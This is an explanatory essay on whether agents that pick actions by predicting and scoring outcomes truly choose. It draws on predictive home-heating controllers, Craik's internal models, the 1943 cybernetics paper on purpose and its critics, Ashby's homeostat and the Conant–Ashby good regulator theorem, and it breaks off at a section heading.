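# How an agent uses an internal model to generate and evaluate its options, and whether that amounts to choice

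## The parts of an agent that chooses by prediction

Some agents decide what to do by predicting the result of each action open to them, scoring the predictions against a standard they hold, and carrying out the action whose predicted result scores best. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a rat, a robot or the controller of a heating system. Much of the work on such agents comes from control theory and cybernetics. Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a quantity, such as speed or temperature, at a desired value. Cybernetics, a related but more speculative field, studies control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the name in 1947 from the Greek for a steersman, according to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, though people often date the field from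 1943, when Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow published a paper about purpose.

People disagree about whether arriving at an action this way amounts to choosing it, and the question is hard to discuss without first describing the parts of the mechanism.

### Two ways to heat a house

The thermostat is the standard first example of a control system, and it does not predict. It measures the room's temperature, switches the heating on when the reading falls below the setting, and switches it off when the reading recovers. The University of Illinois course notes *ECE 486 Control Systems* name the parts. The plant is whatever the system controls, here the room. A sensor measures the quantity of interest, a controller receives the sensor's signal and drives an actuator, and the actuator (the furnace) acts on the plant. Cyberneticians tend to write "regulator" where engineers write "controller".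 The setting on the dial is the objective, the standard inside the agent by which outcomes count as better or worse. In a thermostat, the objective is a single number, called a set point.

A thermostat works by feedback, adjusting its action according to the measured difference between the actual temperature and the one set on the dial. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, describe what such a device needs as a map from readings to actions, in which "temperature too low" leads to "heat" and "temperature high enough" leads to "do not heat". The map does not represent how the room would be in an hour, or how it would be if the furnace stayed off.

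Adding a sensor on the outside wall lets the heater start before the room has begun to cool, which Heylighen and Joslyn call feedforward control. The designer expects that cold outside soon means cold inside, and has built that expectation into the wiring. But the device still goes from a reading to an action without comparing the action with any other. It also goes wrong whenever the expectation is wrong, as in their example, where somebody has just switched on the oven and the heater warms a room that didn't need warming.

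A heater that compares heating now with heating later needs more parts than an ordinary thermostat. Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2024), in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house*, tested one in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana between January and March 2023. An ordinary thermostat still ran the heat pump, but a program chose its set points. Every hour, the program downloaded the weather forecast, searched for the best heating schedule for the next 24 hours, and sent the thermostat only the first set point of that schedule.

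The program's predictions come from an internal model, a process inside the agent that takes a situation and an action and returns a predicted result. Here it is mostly one line of arithmetic:

T′ = 0.8 T + 0.2 (θ + 0.7 Q)

T is the indoor temperature now and T′ the indoor temperature an hour later, both in degrees Celsius. Q is the heating power in kilowatts. θ is the temperature the house would drift toward with no heating. It is a weighted average of the outdoor air temperature and the temperature deep inside the walls, floors and furniture. The full version adds a term for heat from the sun, the occupants and their appliances.

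Suppose it is five in the morning and freezing outside, the house is at its night setting of 18 °C, and the occupants want 20 °C at seven. Using the published figures and leaving out heat from the sun and appliances, θ is about 13.6 °C. One option is to warm the house to 19 °C by six and 20 °C by seven. The other is to hold it at 18 °C until six and do all the warming in the last hour. At its rated seasonal efficiency, the heat pump gives 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but it can supply only about 11 kW of heat. Electric resistance elements supply anything beyond that, giving one unit of heat per unit of electricity.

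| Option | Heat, 5:00–6:00 | Heat, 6:00–7:00 | Electricity, both hours | Highest electric power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat now | 13.5 kW | 14.9 kW | 14.9 kWh | 8.2 kW |
| Heat later | 6.3 kW | 20.6 kW | 16.4 kWh | 13.9 kW |

Heating now puts more heat into the house but uses less electricity, because the pump supplies more of the heat. At the study's price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, this saves about 23 cents. The thermostat alone can't achieve this, because at five o'clock its reading matches its setting and there is no error to correct.

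The program's horizon is the number of steps ahead it predicts before it scores an option. In this example the choice depends on the horizon, because a program that predicted only one hour ahead would compare 6.7 kWh with 2.5 kWh and would wait. The choice depends just as much on the objective. The Indiana program adds up the cost of the energy, a charge for the highest power drawn, and a penalty for each degree the house is above or below the temperature the occupants asked for. (The local utility doesn't charge for peak power, but the researchers included a charge to discourage peaks.) Heating now leaves the house a degree too warm at six, so with a large enough temperature penalty the program would choose "heat later" from the same predictions.

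Over the winter's tests, the program reduced daily heating energy by an average of 19 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 13 to 24 percent), and the house used its strongest stage of resistance heating 83 percent less often. One house occupied by engineering graduate students is a small sample, but we would expect the drop in resistance heating from the arithmetic above.

An agent that chooses by prediction still needs feedback. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, ran a similar controller in an occupied Swiss home, and on about the fourth day of one run somebody opened a window, which no weather forecast includes. The controller measures the house's temperature every 15 minutes and plans again from the new reading instead of the temperature it had predicted. The field runs took place in different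 weather, so they give no fair figure for energy saved. In a simulated apartment in Milan, Shi and Jones compared the predictive controller with one that combined feedback from thermostats with a feedforward rule tying water temperature to outdoor temperature. The predictive controller used 19 to 20 percent less energy and also kept both rooms closer to their temperature limits.

### The scheme as a formula

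Leaving out the plumbing, the forecast heater follows a rule that also fits agents with no resemblance to a heater. In situation s, choose

a* = argmax U(M(s, a)), over all a in A

Here s is the agent's representation of its present situation: the indoor temperature, the hour and the forecast. A is the set of options, and a is any one of them. An option is a response, or a sequence of responses, that the agent represents as something it could do. M is the internal model, which predicts the result of doing a in s. U is the objective, which assigns that result a number, higher for better. "Argmax" picks out the option with the largest number, and a* is that option. Engineers more often minimise a cost function, which is equivalent to U with the sign reversed. If a is a sequence, M runs once for each step, starting each time from the situation it predicted in the step before. If the result is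 uncertain, M may return several results with their probabilities, and the agent maximises the average of U over them.

An agent of this kind can go wrong through M or through U, and the two faults are quite different. For M there is a test, which Heylighen and Joslyn state exactly. Let P be perception, which turns a state of the world w into the agent's representation of it, and let F be the change that action a really brings about. Then M is accurate if

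M(P(w), a) = P(F(w, a))

Perceiving the world and then predicting the effect of an action gives the same representation as taking the action and then perceiving the world. U can't be tested this way because it records a preference, not a prediction.

In a looser sense of "model", even the thermostat's map from readings to actions counts as one. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's theorem about good regulators concerns models in something like that sense. Heylighen and Joslyn require that the system also be able to go through the predicted results of an action without executing it. M in the formula has to be a model in this stricter sense.

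An observer who doesn't know a regulator's U can also grade it by how widely its results scatter. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible result and the sum is over all of them. A room that spends equal time at each of four temperatures has an entropy of 2 bits. A room that stays at one temperature has an entropy of zero, whether that temperature is comfortable or 5 °C.

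### A small-scale model in the head

The idea behind the formula goes back at least to *The Nature of Explanation*, by the Scottish psychologist Craik (1943). Craik starts from the power of thought to predict events, and says that Dewey and other pragmatists had already noted its usefulness. His example is an engineer, who works out whether a bridge will stand instead of building it haphazardly and waiting to see whether it collapses. The engineer translates the external facts into numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into a structure, or at least recognises that events bear it out. He gets much the same answer as he would by building the bridge, without having a bridge in his head.

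According to Craik, machines can do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it reproduces the changing water level at a given place by combining oscillations of various frequencies. Craik therefore defines a model as a physical or chemical system with "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. A model is useful because it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing. For example, the designers of the *Queen Mary* tested a model in a tank instead of experimenting on a full-size liner.

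The tide predictor has only an M, with no actions to compare and no way to score one tide as better than another. Near the end of the chapter, Craik moves from a predictor to an agent by supposing that an organism carries in its head a small-scale model of external reality "and of its own possible actions". Such an organism can try out alternatives, conclude which is best, and react to situations before they arise. This description nearly matches the formula, but Craik doesn't explain what makes one alternative better than another, and says little about how the conclusion moves a limb beyond suggesting that some patterns in the nervous system excite the motor organs.

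Craik offered this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty. His evidence was that some nerve pathways carry impulses that parallel the stimuli that trigger them. This supports the claim that something in the head corresponds to something outside it. It does not show that an animal uses this correspondence to try out alternatives before it moves, which is the claim that matters for choice.

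His phrase about possible actions also has two readings. It may mean only that the model takes an action as one of its inputs, as every M(s, a) does. Or it may mean that the model represents the organism itself, as a body with limits or as something that will make further decisions. An internal model that represents the agent's own body, future actions or decision process is a self-model. An agent can satisfy the first, weaker reading with hardly any self-model.

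*What are mental models?*, an introduction to the psychology of the subject, credits the idea of thinking as work on an inner model to a philosopher before Craik, the American Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce wrote in 1896 that a reasoner forms a diagram of the state of things in the premises and experiments on it mentally. But Peirce's reasoner is looking for a true conclusion, and the passage doesn't discuss choosing an action. Craik's is probably the earliest clear statement of how a model could be used for that. A later work from Cambridge, *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, also takes from Craik the view that the brain is a regulator, which puts thought in the same category as the working of a thermostat.

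### Five questions to put to any such agent

Agents that fit the formula, or appear to, differ in what fills each place in it.

1. Where do the options come from? A designer may list them, or the agent may generate them. In the Indiana house Pergantis and colleagues fixed them by constraints: any schedule is allowed that stays within the capacity of the equipment and keeps the house within 3 °C of the occupants' preference. There are infinitely many of these. The program never lists them but uses an optimisation method that homes in on the best, so it is a little unclear whether it represents each schedule as something it could do.

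2. What predicts their results? It may be an equation, a trained network or a physical device, and it may be good or poor. The Indiana model learned its few parameters from 30 days of hourly data, and its predictions one hour ahead were typically off by about 0.4 °C. Shi and Jones exchanged one predictor for another in a simulated house, four in all, including a neural network. With the comfort setting held fixed, the energy saving stayed between 32.8 and 33.6 percent, which suggests that M really is a separable part.

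3. Is the agent in its own model? The Indiana program models the heat pump it acts through and its own heating over the coming day. It does not model its own planning. Each hour it works out a 24-hour schedule as if it were going to follow the whole of it, although it will discard all but the first step.

4. What scores the predictions, and who set the standard? Shi and Jones let the user state in advance how much discomfort is acceptable, in kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the limits for one hour). The controller then relaxes the temperature limits when the house has run up less discomfort than the budget allows, and withdraws the relaxation when it has run up more. Part of the standard therefore moves with experience, though the budget behind it does not.

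5. What turns the score into an act? A number moves nothing by itself. In Indiana the program sends a set point over Wi-Fi to a thermostat, which does the rest by ordinary feedback. In an animal, or in an agent that reasons about what it is going to do, this last link is much less easy to point to.

### Comparing and choosing

Determinism is the thesis that the present state of the world and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens next. Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true. Incompatibilism is the view that compatibilism is false.

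Heylighen and Joslyn remark that cybernetics treated organisms as in some sense possessing a "free will", because neither the environment nor an organism's inner workings strictly determine its behaviour. The two together could still determine it, as they do in the forecast heater. Given the same measurements, forecast and settings, the program returns the same set point every time. It still compares heating now with heating later, and a different score would have produced a different act. The question is whether making such a comparison is enough for choice, or whether the agent must also have been able to act differently with everything up to that moment unchanged.

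## A homing missile and Ashby's homeostat: pursuing a goal without comparing options

A torpedo that steers itself toward a ship does not compare options. When the ship turns, the torpedo turns after it, and it keeps correcting its course until it hits or runs out of fuel. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, took such a torpedo as their example of a machine that is "intrinsically purposeful". They say little about choice, but if they are right, a machine can have a purpose without predicting the result of any option, which makes it harder to say what predicting and comparing would add.

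### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth was a physiologist and Bigelow an engineer, and with Wiener they wanted one vocabulary for animals and machines. They therefore describe an object only by its input (the outside events that change it) and its output (the changes it makes in its surroundings), and leave its internal structure to a different kind of study. They define behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. That covers almost everything, so they divide behaviour into two classes and then divide the class that interests them again.

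| Division | The half they keep | The half they set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Active: the object supplies the energy of its own output | Passive: a thrown stone, a soaring bird |
| Purpose | Purposeful: an observer may interpret the act as directed to a goal | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Feedback | Teleological: signals from the goal correct the act on the way | Uncorrected: a snake's strike at a frog |
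| Prediction | Predictive: a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be | Non-predictive: an amoeba follows whatever attracts it |

A goal, in this scheme, is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. For the torpedo, this is contact with the ship. A clock has no goal, even though a clockmaker designed it for a purpose, because its movement is not directed toward any particular final condition. A gun has no goal either, because it can be fired at random as readily as at a target. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have one, because reaching the target is part of how it works.

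"Teleology" traditionally means explanation by ends. Rosenblueth and colleagues narrow it to behaviour guided by how far the agent still is from its goal. They also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, which seems to exclude the snake's strike at a frog. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, resolves this by explaining that the snake needs a signal from the frog to begin its strike but gets no further signal during it.

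Steering by error takes very little machinery. In a simple version, the torpedo measures the angle e between its heading and the direction of the ship, and turns through g times that angle. The error that remains is

e′ = (1 − g) e

With g = 0.5, an error of 10° shrinks to 5° and then to 2.5°. With g = 2.2, the torpedo turns too far each time, and the error goes from 10° to −12°, then to 14.4° and −17.3°, until the torpedo loses the ship. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe similar swings in a machine that chases a moving light, and compare them with those of a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. According to Nahas, Wiener first asked whether any such disorder existed, and Rosenblueth knew of one at once. This is fairly good evidence that human movement depends on feedback, but it does not show that everything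 that steers by feedback has purposes in the way the patient does.

The torpedo never has a set of options. It can turn left or right, but each reading of the error leads to one turn, and nothing in the mechanism represents the turn it doesn't make. It has an objective of a sort, zero error, but no internal model.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also use the glass of water to make a point about choice. When someone decides to drink, they argue, she selects a purpose rather than a series of muscle contractions, and the movement follows automatically. On this description, a voluntary act has two parts, selecting a purpose and carrying it out under feedback. The torpedo only carries out the purpose that whoever fired it selected. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the human case to show that purpose is a physiological fact, then move on to machines without noting that their account no longer includes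 selection.

### Predicting a target

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the 1943 paper to an anti-aircraft device that Wiener and Bigelow tried to build during the war. A shell takes time to arrive, so a gun must aim at where the aircraft will be. If an aircraft flies straight at 120 metres per second and the shell needs 10 seconds, the gun must aim 1,200 metres ahead of it. The device extrapolated the aircraft's path from tracking data, using the known limits on how sharply an aircraft can manoeuvre, but by Asaro's account it never worked very well.

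The last division in the classification is therefore prediction, which comes in orders. A cat that heads off a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it foresees only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, of both the target's path and the stone's. Shooting with a sling or a bow takes a higher order still. The senses and the nervous system both limit prediction. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because smell gives it only spatial information. Rosenblueth and colleagues guess that the nervous systems of rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order predictions, while those of people perhaps can, but they cite no experiment for this.

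These orders count the paths an agent has to foresee, not the actions it considers. A cat can make a first-order prediction without representing what would happen if it waited behind the door instead. The stone-thrower comes closer to choosing by prediction, because the stone's path depends on the throw, so a process that predicts the path must take an action as input, as M(s, a) does. But the thrower may work out only the one throw that makes the two paths meet, which requires modeling the result but not scoring one result against another. The 1943 scheme would put this thrower in the same class as one who considers several throws and picks the safest.

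Rosenblueth and colleagues also wanted to show that purpose does not require causes to come after their effects. The torpedo's rudder moves in response to the present signal from the ship, not the future collision. They conclude that teleology, in their restricted sense, is compatible with determinism. They also call purposefulness "quite independent of causality", which Nahas finds unnecessarily radical. He thinks they most likely meant that causes belong to the study of an object's structure and purposes to the study of its behaviour. On that reading, a torpedo can be deterministic in every part and still be purposeful. It does not follow that choice is also compatible with determinism. Someone who thinks that choosing requires the ability to do otherwise in exactly the same circumstances can accept everything the paper says about purpose.

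### Whose goal is it?

The most natural objection is that a machine's goal belongs to the people who designed it or to the person watching it. The American philosopher Richard Taylor made the best-known early objection of this kind in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). *Philosophy of Science* published it that October with a reply from Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder from Taylor.

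Some of Taylor's complaints are about definitions. If behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, then a still object is behaving when other things move around it. This is not a serious problem, since the object supplies no energy and is excluded at the first division. The loose definition of a goal matters more. It depends on the word "correlation", which is left undefined. A torpedo that misses and sinks also reaches a final condition in which it stands in a definite spatial relation to the sea bed, and the definition doesn't explain why the sea bed isn't its goal. Taylor later summed up the difficulty by saying that it is hard to pick out the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

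Feedback partly answers this objection. If the ship had been elsewhere, the torpedo would have steered elsewhere, but moving the sea bed would have made no difference to its steering. An observer can establish this without asking the designer. But the same test doesn't quite identify the ship as the goal. Suppose the torpedo steers by propeller noise, and the ship tows a noisemaker behind it. The torpedo turns and hits the noisemaker. The navy that fired it has failed, but the steering error has gone to zero, as it would have if the torpedo had hit the ship. We can infer from the mechanism a goal of reducing the angle to a source of noise. Sinking ships is the navy's goal. Taylor seems to be right about that, but wrong if he means that there is no goal at all without human purposes.

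Cyberneticians ran into the same difficulty. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter discusses the ball-cock in a lavatory cistern, a float that shuts off the inflow when the water is high enough. We would normally say that the float controls the water level, but the water level also controls the float, and the flow of water might be there to regulate the float's height. Walter resolves this by asking what the designer intended, or by finding experimental evidence of it. We can't tell from the circular process alone which variable is being regulated.

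In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, a reply to Taylor's criticism of their original paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener give the example of a car following a man in order to run him down (quoted in *The Things We Do*). They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls were steering instead of a human driver. If we infer other people's purposes from how they act, it would be arbitrary to reject the same evidence from a machine.

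I think this establishes purpose in their sense, and it rules out any argument that a machine lacks purposes merely because it is made of metal. It does much less to establish choice, because the car could follow the same path whether the human driver considered braking and decided against it or never thought of braking at all.

Walter's own robots show how misleading behaviour can be on this point. His "tortoise", a small wheeled machine of 1948–49, moved toward moderate lights and away from very bright ones. Placed at an equal distance from two equal lights, it went to one without hesitating, and then to the other if the first was too bright up close. Walter called this "obviously a free choice between two equal alternatives", and then explained the mechanism. The tortoise's eye rotated, so it always detected one light before the other and never had two to compare. When a tortoise came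 upon a mirror in Walter's hall, it began to dance and squeal. Its response to the reflection of its own lamp switched the lamp off, which removed the reflection and let the lamp come on again. Walter admits that if he had not known the circuit and had taken the machine for an animal, he would have credited it with recognising itself.

Rosenblueth and Wiener also changed their scheme. According to Nahas, they allowed in their reply that passive behaviour can be purposeful, as when a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel moves. This is consistent, since the needle does reach a final condition in relation to something else. But if a compass needle has a purpose, then so, it seems, does a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, and we no longer learn much about an agent from the fact that it has a purpose. We then have to rely mostly on whether it uses feedback.

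In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some difficulties and that it was fair to rebuke him for not saying what he meant by purpose. He proposed that purposeful behaviour comes from a desire for some result and a belief that the behaviour will lead to it. He added that people do not have to watch themselves to find out what they are trying to do, and that the philosopher R. B. Perry had discussed nearly the same thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

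The point about self-observation is correct, and it shows that outward behaviour is not our only evidence about purposes. Taylor's account of purpose in terms of belief and desire is less decisive against machines than he may have hoped. He allows beliefs that nobody has in mind. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he had given it no thought. If a belief can be that thin, we need an argument to deny that a machine could have one. The torpedo still fails Taylor's condition, in my view, because nothing in it represents the claim that turning left will lead to the ship. But an agent with an internal model and an objective has parts structured like a belief and a desire. Although Taylor offered his account against mechanists, it fits an agent that follows the formula a* = argmax U(M(s, a)) better than it fits the torpedo.

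Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, renewed the attack in 1953. He mainly argued that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo has a receptor, a motor and a feedback link between them, and in a sense so does an animal. But the animal also has needs, because it must keep renewing its body to go on existing, and that is why sensing and moving matter to it. The torpedo is a rather good example for Jonas because success destroys it, while failure lets it survive, at least for a while, and neither result is good or bad for it.

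Jonas also claimed that science could not account for purpose at all. In *Naturalized Teleology*, Sachs (2023) describes Jonas's view that purpose is real, but that the basis for its reality is phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. This part of Jonas's critique is weaker, because my own experience may assure me that I have purposes, but I can't use it to test whether a torpedo or an amoeba has them. Sachs agrees with Jonas that feedback is not enough, and looks for the basis of purpose in the circular organisation of living things, whose parts depend on one another to exist. An engineer or a biologist could look for that kind of organisation without relying on anyone's experience of having purposes.

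The designer's role matters less than it first appears. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep, and the herding serves the shepherd, but the dog itself is eager to do it. (Philosophers raise a similar problem about people whose desires someone else has implanted.) Jonas's objection to the torpedo would hold even if the torpedo had come together by accident.

### The homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby started from homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's name for the processes that keep an animal's temperature, blood sugar and blood pressure within the range it can survive. Ashby called such quantities essential variables. According to Asaro, Ashby proposed in a 1940 paper that a mechanism could protect its essential variables by trial and error. When one of them leaves its range, the mechanism randomly varies whatever else it can control until that variable returns.

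Ashby built the homeostat to demonstrate this. Asaro dates it to 1947, though 1948 is the more usual date. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet that turned in response to electric currents. The angle of the magnet determined the current the unit sent to the others, so a movement in one unit disturbed the other three, whose movements in turn affected the first. The four magnet positions were the essential variables, and each had to stay near the centre of its range. Each unit also had a stepping switch, an electrical part from telephone exchanges that moves from one contact to the next. The position of the switch set how strongly, and in which direction, the incoming currents acted on the magnet. If a magnet stayed outside its limits, the switch stepped to a new setting.

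The homeostat has two feedback loops. In the first, currents continuously move the magnets and may or may not bring them back to the centre. In the second, switches change how the currents act, but only when the magnets go outside their limits.

Two units are enough to see how this works. Let x and y be the distances of the two magnets from the centre, and let p and q be the settings of the two switches:

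dx/dt = −x + p y

dy/dt = −y + q x

The −x and −y terms pull the magnets back towards the centre, and the other terms are the effect of each magnet's neighbour. The pair returns to the centre after a disturbance exactly when pq is less than 1. Suppose both settings are 2 and the limits are 1 unit from the centre. A displacement of 0.1 in each magnet then grows exponentially and reaches the limits after about 2.3 units of time. If one of the switches then lands on −2, the product becomes −4, and the magnets swing in shrinking arcs until they settle.

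Whether one unit's setting works depends on the other's. A setting of 2 works well when the neighbour has −2 and badly when the neighbour has 2, so only the whole combination can succeed or fail. Accounts of the machine usually give each of its four switches 25 positions, which makes 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations.

The homeostat doesn't have to try every combination. If one combination in twenty is stable and each trial picks one at random, the search takes twenty trials on average, however many combinations there are. The picks don't have to be truly random either. A switch that steps through its settings in a fixed order also works, provided the order is unrelated to which settings work, so the machine can be fully deterministic.

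Random search takes impractically long when many parts must succeed at the same time. An illustration usually credited to Ashby has 1,000 independent parts, each with a probability of one half of succeeding in any given second. If all of them must succeed in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹³ years. If each part that succeeds stays as it is while the others keep trying, all 1,000 succeed in about 11 seconds. Even trying the parts one after another takes only 2,000 seconds on average, or about 33 minutes.

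So a large system can adapt by trial and error only if it can keep its partial successes. The homeostat does this to some extent, since a unit within its limits keeps its setting while another unit searches. But the calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and the homeostat's units affect one another, so a setting that was right for one unit may be wrong once its neighbour has changed. An animal whose reactions all affected one another would have much the same problem, and would probably never finish learning anything.

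### Trials in the world

Unlike the torpedo, the homeostat selects its settings. If we reverse the wires to the torpedo's rudder, every correction increases the error, and it will steer away from ships for as long as it runs. If we reverse a connection in the homeostat, the magnets may run to their limits, but then the switches start to step, and the machine can find settings that work with the connection reversed, without anyone having to foresee the fault or work out how to fix it. A machine that relied on a model of its own wiring would do worse here until it had corrected the model.

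The homeostat selects a setting, but it has no M in which to try one out, so it can evaluate a setting only by using it. (Ashby later argued, in his theorem with Conant, that a good regulator must be a model, in the looser sense, of what it regulates.) Each setting either passes or fails, and the machine never compares two of them. It keeps no record of those that failed, so it may return to one, and it stops at the first that passes, even if the next would have been far better. We can see the switch positions as options when we look at the circuit diagram, but the machine doesn't represent them as things it could do.

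Trial and error is safe for a homeostat because a magnet at the end of its range comes to no harm, but a trial may kill an animal. An animal that could predict which plants were poisonous, as Craik's engineer predicts whether a bridge will stand, would have a clear advantage over one that had to taste them. The advantage is largest when an essential variable is at stake, because if that variable leaves its range, the animal may die before it finds a response that works.

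### Are the homeostat's goals its own?

The torpedo's goal concerns an outside object, a ship or a noise, whereas the homeostat's goal concerns its own variables. The homeostat therefore avoids one difficulty with the 1943 definition, which requires signals from the goal at some time. A man searching a drawer for a key that was never there has a purpose, even though no key sends him any signal. The homeostat can similarly fail to find a stable setting because there is none, but it needs no signal from an outside object to detect the failure.

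The homeostat's goal is no more its own than the torpedo's is. Neither Ashby nor anyone else picked the settings it ends up with, but Ashby did pick the limits. He could have put them closer together or further apart, and the machine would have kept to the new ones just as reliably. An animal's limits can't be adjusted like this. If a person's body temperature rises far enough, the processes that regulate it break down too, so the limit is a fact about the body and not a convention. In the homeostat, nothing that does the regulating depends on the magnets staying near the centre, so it would be the same machine with all four stuck at the end of their range.

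It isn't even clear which part of the homeostat "its own" refers to. Nahas quotes Ashby saying that his machine should be understood as "the whole thing, organism and environment". We can treat one unit as the animal and the other three as its surroundings, or divide them two and two, and nothing in the circuit favours either division. If there is no fact about where the agent ends, we can hardly say which goals belong to it.

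Walter's tortoise does slightly better in this respect, although Asaro calls it theoretically trivial. When its batteries ran low, it switched to seeking light and headed for a lamp above its hutch, where contacts recharged it. If it missed the hutch, the whole machine would stop, including the mechanism for finding the hutch. That is at least a simple version of what Jonas thought was missing from machines, although a flat battery is not death and a person can carry the tortoise back to its hutch. The tortoise still doesn't compare options, whereas the heating program in the Indiana house compares schedules every hour but is unaffected if the house freezes.

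## Must a good regulator contain a model? The theorem of Conant and Ashby and its repairs

Ashby built the homeostat to show that a machine can regulate without a model of its surroundings. Some twenty years later he helped to write a proof that a good regulator has to be a model (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Conant and Ashby noted that engineers treated model-making as one optional method among several, useful for managing air traffic or flows of money. They concluded that it is compulsory, and that the brain must model its environment because it regulates its owner's survival.

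An agent that fits the formula a* = argmax U(M(s, a)) needs an internal model M. If every good regulator had one, as Conant and Ashby claimed, every animal that keeps itself alive would already have a large part of what it needs to choose by prediction. Their proof works, but what they call a model is much less than M.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns three sets. S contains the states of the system that the regulator has to cope with, such as the positions of the aircraft around an airport. R contains the regulator's actions, such as the instructions a control tower can give, and Z contains the outcomes, from safe landings to collisions. An outcome map ψ gives the outcome z = ψ(r, s) of each action r in each state s.

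Each state s has a fixed probability p(s). The regulator sees the state and takes each action r with probability p(r | s). These probabilities and ψ determine how often each outcome occurs, and so the entropy H(Z) of the outcomes. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if no other regulator would give a lower H(Z). They preferred entropy to other measures of success, such as the root-mean-square error, because it also applies to outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

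The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a map h from S to R, taking the action h(s) whenever the state is s. "Simplest" means only that the regulator does not randomise where randomising gains nothing.

The main step in the proof is the lemma that if an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, both lead to the same outcome there. Suppose instead that in state s, action r₁ leads to z₁ and r₂ leads to a different outcome z₂, and the regulator takes each with some probability. Let z₁ be the more frequent of the two overall, with probability a, and let z₂ have probability b. Shifting a little probability from r₂ to r₁ in state s makes z₁ more frequent and z₂ rarer by the same amount, and leaves every other outcome as it was. The entropy then changes at a rate of log₂(b/a), which is negative. (If a and b start out equal, a shift in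 either direction lowers the entropy.) The original regulator was therefore not optimal, since another achieves a lower entropy.

If an optimal regulator randomises in some state, all the actions it takes there have the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without changing H(Z). Once it has done this in every state, each p(r | s) is one or zero, so the regulator is a map from states to actions.

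For example, let a disturbance s be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the regulator add r = −1, 0 or 1, and let the outcome be z = s + r.

| Rule | Outcomes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing: r = 0 | −1, 0 and 1, each with probability 1/3 | 1.585 bits |
| r = −s, except that when s = 0 a coin decides between r = 0 and r = 1 | 0 with probability 5/6, 1 with probability 1/6 | 0.65 bits |
| r = −s | 0 every time | 0 |

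The coin-flip rule fails the lemma's condition because its two actions in state 0 lead to different outcomes. The entropy of the outcome is (5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6, or about 0.65 bits, and it falls steadily to zero as the regulator takes r = 1 less often. Of the 27 maps from three states to three actions, only r = −s brings the entropy to zero.

### What the map leaves out

Anyone who sees r in this example can work out s, so r = −s is about the most favourable case for calling the regulator a model. Suppose the outcome is instead z = s × r, where s is the pressure behind a valve and r is the valve's opening. Keeping the valve shut is optimal because it gives z = 0 in every state. The map h then takes every state to the same action, and nobody could learn anything about the pressure by looking at the valve. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) includes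 the same objection about constant regulators, and treats the theorem as a neat result about random variables and entropy that has little to do with models.

Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, as with the room that stays at 5 °C. If the regulator in the first example could add anything from −2 to 2, the rule r = 1 − s would give the outcome 1 every time. That rule would be as optimal as r = −s. But if z is a ship's heading error in degrees, r = 1 − s would keep the ship one degree off the course that r = −s holds.

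In the formula, U is the score for the predicted result of one action in one situation. Conant and Ashby's theorem has nothing that corresponds to U, because they began with a set of good outcomes and then replaced it with H(Z). H(Z) is a property of the whole distribution of outcomes, so it can't be used to score a single outcome. For example, whether the regulator should turn state 0 into outcome 1 depends on what it does in states −1 and 1.

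For the question of choice, the most important omission is that the regulator doesn't predict or compare anything. Given s, it takes h(s). Conant and Ashby remark that the search for the best regulator is a search among the maps from S to R. A designer who went through all 27 maps in the example would certainly be comparing options, but the resulting regulator may be a table with three rows.

It is also unclear how much ordinary control the theorem covers. Conant and Ashby divide regulation into error control (feedback) and control by cause (feedforward). A cow uses both to regulate its temperature. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, which is error control. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, which is control by cause. Conant and Ashby think error control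 is inferior because it always lets some variation through. They deal mainly with control by cause but claim that the theorem holds for both. One commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), which extends the proof, objected that a room thermostat regulates without modelling anything, and that it falls outside the theorem along with the rest of control theory.

### Two repairs by Wentworth

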